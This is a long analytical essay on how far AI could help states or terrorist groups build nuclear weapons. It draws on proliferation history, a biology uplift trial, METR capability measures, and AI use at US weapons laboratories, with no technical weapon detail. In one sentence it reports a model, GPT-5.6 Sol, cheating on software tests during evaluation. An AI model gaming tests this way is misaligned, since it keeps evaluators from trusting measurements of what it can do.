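Iraq had money and scientists too, as a writer in The New York Review of Books points out, but it did not build a weapon. Hymans dates its decision to 1982 and the end of the programme to 1991. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, thinks Iraq was dangerously close to a major breakthrough when the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War interrupted it. Dennis thinks Iraq might eventually have built a bomb, but could never have built many with its slow production method. On either account, Iraq had not solved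 the problem of material after nine years, and war ended the programme before it was clear whether it would.

Libya tried for much longer and got less far. Hymans counts 33 years from 1970, when it decided to start the programme, until it gave up. It began with almost nothing, but oil made it rich enough to buy what it lacked, and A.Q. Khan apparently promised it a complete system for producing weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used such a system. Muammar Gaddafi, the country's ruler, had already bought advanced conventional weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate.

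Libya could pay for production equipment and had found a willing seller, but it never had the material for a bomb because it lacked both the people to turn the equipment into a working plant and an organisation that could direct them. A state has to make the material itself, so getting it is partly a problem of knowledge and management. A terrorist group would have to steal or buy the material, and the obstacle is mostly that it is guarded or that no one will sell it.

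Pakistan's experience also suggests that a bomb programme needs more than material and designs. Dennis cites press reports that China gave Pakistan a bomb design in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. If the reports are true, Pakistan received the two things that proliferators are usually short of. Dennis thinks this barely sped up its programme, because Pakistani engineers still had to learn for themselves how to build the weapon.

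### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

Aum Shinrikyo and Al Qaeda, the two groups that went furthest in trying to get nuclear weapons, both had money and some access to scientists. RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005), a study for the US Air Force, found no other group with a comparable commitment to getting them.

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that only his followers would survive a coming nuclear war. It recruited more than 300 scientists, partly by promising them unlimited funds for their own research. Their degrees were in subjects such as medicine and biochemistry, and none was clearly a nuclear physicist. RAND considers many of them second-rate. The cult also recruited at least two Russian nuclear scientists, according to US congressional investigators.

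From 1992 Aum cultivated senior Russian officials and reportedly paid one of them between $500,000 and $1 million. A leading member's notebook mentioned buying a nuclear warhead for $15 million, though it is unclear whether he discussed this with a seller. The Russians did not sell the cult a warhead. In 1993 Aum bought a sheep farm in Australia, sent 25 people there and looked for uranium, but found little. It made more progress with chemical weapons, and in 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin.

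Al-Qaeda began looking for nuclear weapons in the early 1990s. It had substantial funds and found shelter first in Sudan and then in Afghanistan. In Sudan, swindlers tricked it with worthless material. In Afghanistan, it consulted Pakistani nuclear scientists, but documents that investigators recovered after the 2001 invasion suggested that it had made little progress with a design. One American official said that even if somebody had given al-Qaeda the plans for a bomb, it could not have used them.

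RAND suggests several reasons for al-Qaeda's failure, including a lack of the right experts, material that was better guarded than people assumed, and too many weapons projects at once. We cannot tell from the record which mattered most. Neither group obtained suitable material, so neither reached the stage of weaponisation, where a lack of skill might well have stopped it too. The National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024) judges the probability of nuclear terrorism to be low both because governments control access to weapons and material and because a group would find a device difficult to make.

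Robert Selden, one of the Livermore experimenters, thought a terrorist group could build a weapon if it had great technical skill and a lot of resources. Aum and al-Qaeda had the resources but not the skill. A modern chatbot might have narrowed that gap, but Asahara might equally have learned from it that Aum's sheep farm in Australia left the group very far from having a bomb. Sound advice could have pushed both groups towards easier weapons sooner. Those weapons would still have harmed people, but their use would not count as nuclear proliferation.

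### Do programmes fail for lack of skill or of management?

Scholars have proposed different explanations for why states succeed or fail, and each leads to a different expectation about AI.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue from the history of weapons programmes and designers' own recollections that skill learned by doing is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They think that if every designer stopped work and trained no successor, the bomb would to some extent be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted one later would have to reinvent part of it despite all the documents left behind.

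Even clever physicists underestimated such skill in the first American programme. MacKenzie and Spinardi, summarising their research in The Independent, recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not taken seriously. Later programmes had similar trouble. The Soviet Union had documents from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, but by Dennis's account it still took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Americans.

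Los Alamos needed several thousand people because it had to discover whether a bomb was possible, then design, build and test it. The three physicists at Livermore already knew that a bomb was possible, could read twenty years of published science, and had to produce only a design. Published knowledge had made designing a bomb much easier, but the engineering still had to be done.

If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, AI models that learn from written text will miss much of the knowledge that matters. But their argument applies most strongly to the established powers' sophisticated weapons. Dennis reports that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the country had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. A state that wants one crude weapon does not need designers that skilled.

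Dennis also points out that equipment can replace skill. When biologists first used PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one unusually dexterous technician. Laboratories now buy a machine to do the work. The barrier can therefore shrink over time, with or without AI. He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failures, but probably does not stop it. On that view, AI that passed on some of this skill would mostly save time for states that could have succeeded anyway.

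Hymans blames management. He argues that scientists and engineers do careful work over many years only if their leaders respect their professional judgement, and that rulers of states with weak institutions tend to interfere, threaten and demand quick results. A Carnegie Endowment (2013) review of his book describes two contrasting cases. In China, Mao Zedong gave the bomb high priority and left the work to a gifted manager, and China tested one. In Yugoslavia, President Tito ordered his generals to build a bomb after India's 1974 test, but they never did.

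By his count, all seven projects that states launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten launched since, only three had succeeded when he wrote, after about 17 years on average. Six had failed, and Iran's was undecided. If the ten successes had fallen at random among the 16 projects with a known outcome, the chance that they would include all seven early projects would be only about one in a hundred. If spreading knowledge and better technology were making bombs steadily easier to build, later projects should have succeeded more often and faster. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling had predicted that within 10 or 15 years even fairly unindustrialised countries would not find it difficult to build a bomb.

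The evidence that management is the cause is weaker. The 17-year average comes from only three projects, which took South Africa 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29. Without North Korea, the average would be 11.5. Foreign military action also helped end two of the six failed projects, since the Gulf War interrupted Iraq's programme and Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007. The early starters included the world's leading industrial powers, so later starters may have failed more often partly because they were weaker. Hymans considers economic resources, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and leaders' determination as alternative explanations, and finds each useful but insufficient. Researchers may also judge a programme well managed simply because it succeeded.

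Braut-Hegghammer, who has studied Iraq and Libya, argues that rulers who take all power for themselves weaken the institutions that a weapons programme needs. Saddam Hussein split Iraq's state into competing parts, and Gaddafi did more damage by dismantling much of Libya's. But in a talk at the VCDNP, she said both programmes failed mainly because neither leader made the bomb his top priority.

If bad management is the main reason programmes fail, advice from a chatbot will do little to help them. An engineer who is too frightened to tell his minister about a problem will still hide it after an AI model has explained how to fix it. AI might help more if it allowed a programme to employ far fewer people, because there would be fewer people to mismanage. Hymans wrote before this was plausible, so his evidence cannot settle whether it would work.

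### Is enrichment already within reach?

Kemp (2014), a former science adviser at the US State Department, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that the technical barrier to making fissile material has already fallen for most states. He studied the history of 21 programmes to build gas centrifuges, the machines most states now use to enrich uranium, and he and his colleagues interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he concluded that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with few people and minimal technical resources, which many or most developing countries could now match. Ordinary states had gained industrial ability while the machines stayed the same.

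Kemp thinks export controls cannot stop states from using centrifuges to build a bomb, and that governments should do more to address the reasons states want nuclear weapons. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that most of the countries able to build a bomb this way had chosen not to. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but did not build a bomb.

Kemp and Hymans appear to disagree about whether proliferation has become easier because they measure different things. Kemp counts countries that developed centrifuges. Hymans counts the years from the decision to build a bomb to its completion, which include running a production plant for long enough, weaponisation, and delays from anything that goes wrong in a large organisation. A country could therefore develop centrifuges and still take many years to build a bomb, or never build one. Kemp and Hymans agree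 about Libya. Kemp told MIT News that a state still has to know how to run a research programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed at this.

Kemp's conclusion implies that AI would add little to enrichment, since most states could manage it without AI. But if states can already make material, the difficulty of weaponisation and the fear of being caught account for more of what holds them back, so AI that helped with either would matter more.

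### A worked example

An attempt to build a weapon succeeds only if the actor gets the material, turns it into a weapon, and avoids being stopped along the way. For a single attempt:

Chance of success = chance of getting material × chance of weaponisation × chance of avoiding interruption

The table applies this to three actors. All the numbers are invented. In this example, AI helps only with weaponisation, and every actor has an even chance of avoiding interruption.

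| Actor | Material | Weaponisation, without AI → with AI | Avoiding interruption | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state group | 0.001 | 0.3 → 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.00015 | 0.0003 |
| Less-resourced state | 0.2 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Latent state | 0.9 | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

AI doubles the non-state group's chance of success, but only to 3 in 10,000. The less-resourced state's chance rises most in absolute terms, from 5 in 100 to 8 in 100. The latent state's chance hardly changes, because it would probably have managed weaponisation without AI. With AI, about 270 attempts by non-state groups would produce as many expected successes as one attempt by a less-resourced state.

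The harm AI adds depends on the absolute rise in the chance of success, multiplied by the number of actors who would try. Doubling the risk can therefore be unimportant, and do less harm than a smaller proportional increase elsewhere.

The results depend on who is right about how hard material is to get. AI advice on the other steps adds more risk when material is easier to obtain. Suppose Kemp is right and a less-resourced state has a 0.6 chance of getting material, rather than 0.2. Its chance of success without AI would be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.15. AI help with weaponisation would raise it to 0.24, a gain three times as large as in the table.

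Hymans's argument points the other way, because the example treats skill in getting material and skill in weaponisation as unrelated. A badly run programme is likely to be bad at both. Suppose that half of less-resourced states run their programmes well and half run them badly, with these invented chances:

| Programme | Material | Weaponisation, without AI → with AI | Success without AI | Success with AI |
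|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 0.38 | 0.8 → 0.95 | 0.152 | 0.181 |
| Badly run | 0.02 | 0.2 → 0.65 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Average of the two | 0.20 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.077 | 0.094 |

The average chances of getting material and of weaponisation are the same as before, but AI now adds only about 0.017 to the average chance of success, compared with 0.03 in the first table. Most of the help goes to badly run programmes, which almost never get the material they would need to use it. If Hymans is right, estimates that treat each stage separately will exaggerate what AI advice does for weaker states.

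### If AI also helps with the material

Advice on weaponisation is of limited use to a state that is short of material. Even if AI made weaponisation certain, the less-resourced state's chance of success would reach only 0.2 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.10. Certain access to material would instead raise the chance to 0.25, even with no help on weaponisation.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI doubles the group's and the less-resourced state's chances of getting material and raises the latent state's chance from 0.9 to 0.95.

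| Actor | No AI | AI helps with weaponisation only | AI helps with material only | AI helps with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state group | 0.00015 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| Less-resourced state | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Latent state | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The less-resourced state's chance more than triples. Separately, the two kinds of help would add 0.03 and 0.05, but together they add 0.11, because better weaponisation raises that chance more when the state is more likely to have material.

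The arithmetic is much more certain than AI's ability to double a state's chance of producing material. Allison and Herzog expect language models to guide decisions about enrichment, reactors and reprocessing, as well as weaponisation. Most of the specialists Bajema and Zarka consulted expected only modest gains in efficiency. Libya's experience supports the specialists' view, because Khan's network offered it equipment as well as advice and it still made little progress. To help more than the network did, AI would have to do the work of the competent engineers and managers Libya lacked. AI is more likely to help a state that has competent engineers but little nuclear experience, because that state could act on good advice.

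The non-state group has only a tiny chance of stealing or buying material, and that chance would still be tiny if it doubled. AI advice on weaponisation therefore adds almost nothing to the danger while the group has no material. If the group already has material, its chance of success is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, and the same advice raises that to 0.30, an increase of 15 percentage points.

A group could also get material from a government. The National Academies warn that some organisations fall between states and terrorist groups, including armed proxies that states sometimes lose control of. A group with a state sponsor might have a better chance of getting material than the 0.001 in the example. If that chance were 0.01, the group's chance of success with AI help on weaponisation would be 0.003, ten times that of a group without a sponsor. The National Academies think fear of being identified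 would presumably deter most governments from secretly using a proxy to deliver a nuclear weapon, so this remains a remote danger.

Neither kind of help would raise the latent state's chance of success much, because most of its risk of failure comes from interruption. Even if it were certain to get the material and build the weapon, its chance of success would rise only from 0.43 to 0.50. If AI instead left its technical ability unchanged but raised its chance of avoiding interruption from 0.5 to 0.7, its chance of success would rise from 0.43 to 0.60.

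## How far can AI replace skilled people and hands-on work?

AI can now do much more of the work that people do on computers than it could in early 2024, but it has made far less difference in workshops and laboratories. Specialists who expect AI to help weapons programmes only modestly tend to assume that it supplies information while people do the physical work, which was a fair description of the early 2024 models. AI's ability to replace people matters most to states like Libya, which could buy equipment but lacked the engineers and managers to make it work.

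### Five kinds of help

*A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs* (Stewart, 2024) lists five ways a language model might help someone produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model could outline the process, solve technical problems, write code for simulations, design parts, and send the designs to a manufacturer. When Stewart wrote the paper, models could do most of these things poorly or not at all.

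An AI-written outline of a production process mostly repeats what is already in books and on the web. Stewart thought such outlines added so little that blocking them would usually be disproportionate. Newer models write better outlines, but the information was already public, so this kind of help has grown least in importance.

Help with technical problems has changed more. In 2024 a model could diagnose a fault from a text log, and Stewart expected that it would soon do so from images and video. Models can now examine photographs of a user's work. This help goes further than an outline does, because a book cannot explain why a particular part came out wrong. Stewart pointed out that a model giving such help to a foreign national might also breach export controls, which cover technical assistance with weapons and many dual-use technologies.

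He expected code to be one of the main ways models could help, because so much weapons and reactor work depends on simulation. He thought models would first operate existing specialist software and might replace it only later. Models have since become much better at writing and running software.

Stewart's cover image illustrated how poor models were at design. He had asked an image generator for a picture about language models and weapons proliferation, and it produced a control room with gibberish text. Two years later, American weapons laboratories used a commercial AI model to help design a test vehicle that flew.

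Manufacturing has probably changed least for an outsider. Stewart thought somebody would inevitably connect models to manufacturing services once the models could design parts. An AI agent that can use a website can submit an order, but a company still has to accept the job and make the part, and the company would need an export licence for some items.

Stewart warned that the limits of the 2024 models could disappear quickly. He left open the question of whether a model can pass on tacit knowledge, which only a test of people doing practical work can answer.

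### A laboratory test with beginners

The best public test so far is in biology. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that represented parts of producing a virus.

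Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed the sequence. One more completion in the AI group would have made the groups almost equal, so the result doesn't show that AI either helped or hindered people.

AI seemed to help more with single tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even if they didn't finish it.

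The same statistical model estimated that AI made success at the whole core sequence only 1.3 times as likely, with an upper limit of 2.35. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success at all three would be nearly three times as likely. The overall gain may have been smaller partly because the help was uneven. The AI models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong answers in a task that required an exact choice of materials.

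The participants' habits may help explain why tacit knowledge was hard to get from a chatbot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show what a skilled person's hands are doing. People who used AI more did not do better, and over the eight weeks the AI group became less confident that the models were useful. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

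Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both how many beginners would succeed and how much AI would help. The researchers also expected growing cells to be difficult, since people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants without AI managed it. Most of the evidence on AI and nuclear weapons is also expert opinion, which could be wrong in similar ways.

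### What the trial can say about nuclear work

Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so their trial did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, which are the most difficult parts of a nuclear programme. The European Leadership Network, a security policy think tank, considers a nuclear weapon far harder to make than some chemical or biological weapons because it requires so many resources and so much technical knowledge. The trial therefore probably overstates how much AI would help a non-state group in practice.

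The participants could also try each task as often as they liked, and a biologist who ruins a dish of cells can start another. Someone with a small amount of stolen uranium has very little to practise on, so advice that is right most of the time is less useful to them.

The trial may understate how much AI could help a state. State programmes employ teams of trained engineers, and Hong and colleagues note that AI has helped trained researchers work faster in other demonstrations. The trial tested the people least able to use AI well, so it provides little evidence about how far AI could extend what experts can do.

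The study also used models from mid-2025, and participants got access to GPT-5 only on day 28. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, because models, the tools built around them and people's skill in using them will all improve.

### How fast the models have improved

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

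In January 2026, METR listed GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a time horizon of 214 minutes. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, about four and a half times as long. A correction in March lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%, too little to change the overall trend.

The newest figures are very imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted the model's cheating, and METR considered none of them reliable.

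Succeeding half the time is also a low standard. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

AI progress may be getting faster, at least at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent about eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the change to using AI to develop new models. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

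Other recent evidence suggests that AI is less capable in ordinary work than in such tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that their staff's work is messier than the tests, and that AI can complete only much shorter pieces of it. He also finds that the gap between the tests and this work has been growing. He doesn't dispute that models have improved since 2024, and his argument bears more on forecasts of future AI.

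### From software to factories

Engineers in a weapons programme need software to run simulations, analyse measurements, control equipment and keep records. A model that can work on a software problem for the equivalent of two working days could take over jobs that would once have required a programmer. Allison and Herzog argue that AI could replace some of the people a secret programme has to recruit, and this is one way it could do so.

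AI has a much smaller effect on the total number of people needed. In an invented example, an enrichment plant employs 300 people, 60 of whom work mainly on computers. If AI did nine-tenths of those 60 people's work, the plant would still need 246 people. The saving would matter more than its size suggests if those 60 were the hardest people to find, and less if the programme was short of technicians.

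Software also suits AI because a model can run a program, read any error and try again within seconds. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and METR found that models did worse when the work was messier. In a factory, a fault may go unnoticed for weeks, and the cause may be a worn tool, impure material or a tired operator.

The same model can be very useful for computer work and disappointing in a workshop, where a failed attempt can waste much more time and material. Suppose that a model's instructions work half the time and each attempt is independent, so that success takes two attempts on average. If an attempt takes an hour on a computer, that means two hours, but if it takes a month in a workshop, it means two months and twice the material.

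AI could still reduce the need for experienced staff on the factory floor. It could compare sensor readings with past faults, or use a photograph to suggest what a technician should check. But somebody has to take the right photograph and carry out the repair, and the model needs examples of similar faults. The ability to complete long software tasks doesn't provide that person or those examples, so METR's results are weak evidence about how soon AI could run a plant.

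### 3D printing and robots

Machines that turn a digital design directly into an object could reduce the manual skill a programme needs. Hoffman and Volpe (2018), in *Internet of Nuclear Things*, thought the spread of 3D printing over the following decade could challenge the main controls on nuclear proliferation. A Stanley Center workshop report from the same period called the risks "mostly theoretical at this point".

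Most of that decade has now passed, and the evidence of harm is still thin. Montgomery finds no sign that 3D printing has made the spread of weapons of mass destruction more likely, although the study he cites for this dates from 2017. He thinks it could help make some parts of the equipment that produces fissile material, but only with expensive machines and a lot of tacit knowledge. He therefore thinks it is more likely to help nuclear-armed states improve their arsenals than to help other states get nuclear weapons.

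A more recent study of conventional arms supports his point about skill. *Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment* (Grand-Clément and Reinertsen, 2026) finds that armed forces mostly print parts rather than complete weapons. Quality varies, certification is difficult, and too few people have advanced skills. People have to create a good digital design and choose the machine's settings before printing, then finish and inspect the part afterwards.

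AI is best suited to the digital stages of 3D printing. It could help design parts and suggest printer settings, which would ease part of the skills shortage that Grand-Clément and Reinertsen describe. It would help less with finishing and inspection. A printed part may have hidden flaws, and an actor without good testing equipment might not discover them until the part failed.

The history of printed guns suggests that 3D printing shouldn't be dismissed because its early results are poor. When the first design for a fully printed gun appeared online in 2013, many people considered it crude. Later designs were durable and lethal, and armed groups in Myanmar now print weapons and some drone parts. But enthusiasts improved the designs by sharing files and testing them, which is hard to do for equipment that few people have and that governments watch for. Guns also don't require any material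 as scarce as highly enriched uranium.

Export controls on 3D printing have caught up unevenly. Cannon, Biegalski and Erickson (2022) wrote in *Additive manufacturing* that very few controls applied to the technology's use in the nuclear industry. By 2026, according to Grand-Clément and Reinertsen, several international arrangements covered certain advanced printers and materials. Digital designs and advice remain harder to control because they can cross a border without a shipment. AI widens that gap because it could produce a design inside the country that wanted it, with no transfer to license.

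There is even less nonproliferation research on robots. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute examined robotics together with AI and 3D printing in a report on biological weapons, and the trade publication 3D Printing Industry summarised the risks as no cause for alarm. Neither gives much guidance about nuclear work.

There are still reasons to expect robots to be slow to help a new weapons programme. Factories usually automate jobs they repeat thousands of times, because setting up a robot takes time and skill. A small programme would make few copies of unusual parts, so it would have less to gain. Companies developed machines to copy DNA because laboratories everywhere wanted to buy them, and no similar market exists for most weapons work. This reasoning would weaken if general-purpose robots could learn a new job from a few demonstrations or written instructions. A programme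 could then buy them for ordinary industrial reasons, as it can already buy general AI models.

### What American weapons laboratories have gained

The United States shows what AI can do for a state that already has experts, equipment and secret data. In August 2025 the NNSA (2025) announced that Los Alamos was running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that the country's three nuclear weapons laboratories share. It planned to use them for tasks such as analysing measurements, planning experiments and studying how plutonium ages. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that researchers with security clearances would help review how the laboratories used its models for nuclear security.

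The clearest result so far is Aires Tide, an 11-foot cone-shaped vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet in flight. It is not a weapon and contains no fissile material. The NNSA (2026) dropped it from 32,000 feet in two successful tests in May 2026, and says developing it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing. The agency gave no costs or timetable to support this. It also used supercomputers and 3D printing alongside AI, and the announcement doesn't show how much of the savings came from AI.

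Brandon Williams, who heads the agency, describes the process in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*. Engineers gave a commercial frontier model the requirements, and it produced thousands of possible designs. Simulations on a second supercomputer narrowed them down, the engineers and the model refined the best ones, and people chose and checked the final version. Williams calls a machine the principal designer and says the method doesn't depend on scarce engineering talent, as earlier design work did.

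His own account shows that the method still relied heavily on skilled people. The engineers knew what to ask for and could judge the result. An industry team had spent most of a year installing its AI model on Venado. The laboratories also had simulation software they trusted, an eight-ton industrial printer and the use of an Army proving ground in Utah, where they tested the vehicle. AI reduced the work of getting from requirements to a design, but the organisation using it could already build such vehicles without it.

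A latent state with a good aerospace industry could probably copy much of this, because designing a test vehicle is close to ordinary aerospace engineering. That would help it develop a way to deliver a nuclear weapon. Aires Tide is much weaker evidence that AI could speed up the design of the nuclear device itself, and it is not evidence about the production of fissile material.

The laboratories say commercial models have limits in nuclear work. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, the leader of a joint project says such models "often fall short" on the agency's questions because they were not trained on its specialised data. The three laboratories have therefore built their own prototype. Each laboratory trains a copy on its own data and shares only the resulting weights, the model's internal settings. Software averages the three sets of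 weights and sends the result back for another round of training, so the secret data never leave the laboratory that holds them.

Aires Tide and the joint project support different sides of the argument about data. A commercial model did well on a general engineering problem, as Allison and Herzog would expect. People working on specialised nuclear questions still wanted classified data, even with access to some of the best commercial models, which fits Bajema and Zarka's view.

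AI models give the United States less of an advantage than its data do, because other governments can buy or download many of the same kinds of model but not the results of more than a thousand American nuclear tests. In FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, Williams said that his agency had led the world's demand for supercomputers for 30 years, but that private investment in AI now far exceeds the government's. He said the government could no longer spend five to seven years buying a system, because the technology would advance in the meantime. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a classified cloud service built with Amazon, partly to keep up.

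## Would a secret programme be caught, and would AI make more states try?

A latent state gains more from avoiding interruption than from better engineering, so its chances of getting a bomb depend largely on whether anyone notices its programme in time to stop it. Outsiders have noticed several secret programmes, but the first clue rarely came from routine inspections. Most states that could build a bomb have decided not to, so whether a state tries is a separate question.

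### How hidden programmes came to light

Iraq did some of its secret work at a site that IAEA inspectors already visited. The inspectors were checking the material Iraq had declared, and they missed the secret work until Iraq's defeat in 1991 gave them far wider powers to search. Defectors then pointed them to hidden work, and laboratories found traces of nuclear material that contradicted Iraq's cover stories.

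Ordinary inspection worked best in North Korea. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples from the country's plutonium plant and found that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. American satellite images then pointed to undeclared waste sites. The discovery did not prevent North Korea's first nuclear test 14 years later. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Proliferation Case Studies* lists six North Korean nuclear explosions between 2006 and 2017. In 2010 North Korea surprised visiting American specialists by showing them a centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, even though satellites had photographed the site for years.

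An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. Western intelligence agencies had already found a second plant, at Fordow, when Iran sent the IAEA a short, vague letter about it in 2009. Defectors may have contributed much to what those agencies knew. Hvylya's *CIA defectors enable Stuxnet, the Iran deal and the 2025 air strikes*, a second-hand summary of reporting in The New Yorker, describes a CIA source with access to Natanz. It also cites Gary Samore, a former American official, as saying that the agency's thorough knowledge of the programme made negotiators confident that the 2015 nuclear deal would cover all of Iran's enrichment.

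Syria came close to finishing a reactor before Israel found and bombed it in 2007. Israeli intelligence had reportedly gone back over its files after failing to notice Libya's purchases from A.Q. Khan's network, and that review helped it find the reactor. IAEA inspectors saw the site only after the bombing.

Of these five discoveries (two of them in Iran), inspectors made only the one in North Korea. But inspections also force a government that wants a bomb to build separate secret plants, which take years and leave more traces. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* says that inspectors have the means to verify with high confidence what a state declares, but that a state could still hide old stocks or produce new material in secret.

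This record contains only detected programmes, so nobody can calculate from it how many escape detection. Intelligence agencies have also overestimated programmes. American intelligence misjudged the state of Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 invasion, according to a study from Ifri, a French research institute. Intentions are even harder to judge. In a declassified study summarised by the Wilson Center, the CIA reported "no hard evidence" that Iraq was intent on a nuclear capability, and argued only that seeking one would fit Iraq's regional ambitions.

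### What AI adds for inspectors and analysts

AI can search far more images and records than people have time to read. Allison and Herzog describe software that detects changes in satellite pictures, including thermal images that might show heat from a reactor or an enrichment plant. Intelligence agencies run pattern-recognition software on trade, financial and shipping records. The organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban uses machine learning to distinguish earthquakes from explosions, but an explosion reveals a programme only after the programme has built a working device.

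How well these tools work in practice is less clear. Allison and Herzog report that combining AI with thermal images shows early promise, but say automatic detection remains difficult because states disguise nuclear sites.

Combining sources should reduce false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of 10,000 industrial sites hides an enrichment plant, and that image software would catch it 90% of the time but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Analysts would face about 100 false alarms. If they investigated only sites that were also flagged by trade-record software, and that software was equally accurate and made independent errors, they would face about one false alarm, while the chance of catching the real plant would fall from 90% to 81%. In practice the errors would overlap, because a large factory that imports specialised machinery is more likely to look suspicious in both sources.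 A state that made its own equipment might never trigger the trade alarm.

Software cannot find a signal that no sensor has collected. In *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), Kemp found that nobody had deployed a robust system for detecting secret programmes from environmental traces, partly because of high costs, the limits of the detectors and simple countermeasures. He concluded that long-term verification of nuclear agreements would have to rely on other methods.

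The IAEA can use AI at declared plants to pick out unusual events in surveillance video or to compare a plant's readings with a "digital twin", a detailed computer model of the plant. This should save inspectors time, but mostly at sites where inspections already work well.

The law also limits how far inspectors can follow up a good lead. Satellite images need no permission from the suspected state, but inspectors usually have to enter a building to learn what is inside, and they need a legal right to do so. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, in February 2021, and they have not had that access since, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

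States also worry about where inspection data end up. When the United States offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran complained that the reward could tempt IAEA inspectors into spying. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, replied that the agency would try to protect confidential information. An AI system that pooled video and plant records from many countries would add to this concern.

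The IAEA is also short of money. Grossi told the UN Security Council that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in a year, at over 1,400 facilities, or about ten days per facility, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of its additional monitoring in Iran, under the Protocol and the 2015 deal, at €10.4 million a year. Voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million of this, and donors had pledged enough only until the end of January 2026. An agency that depends on short-term pledges will find it hard to develop a new tool and then spend years validating it.

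### Iran since the strikes

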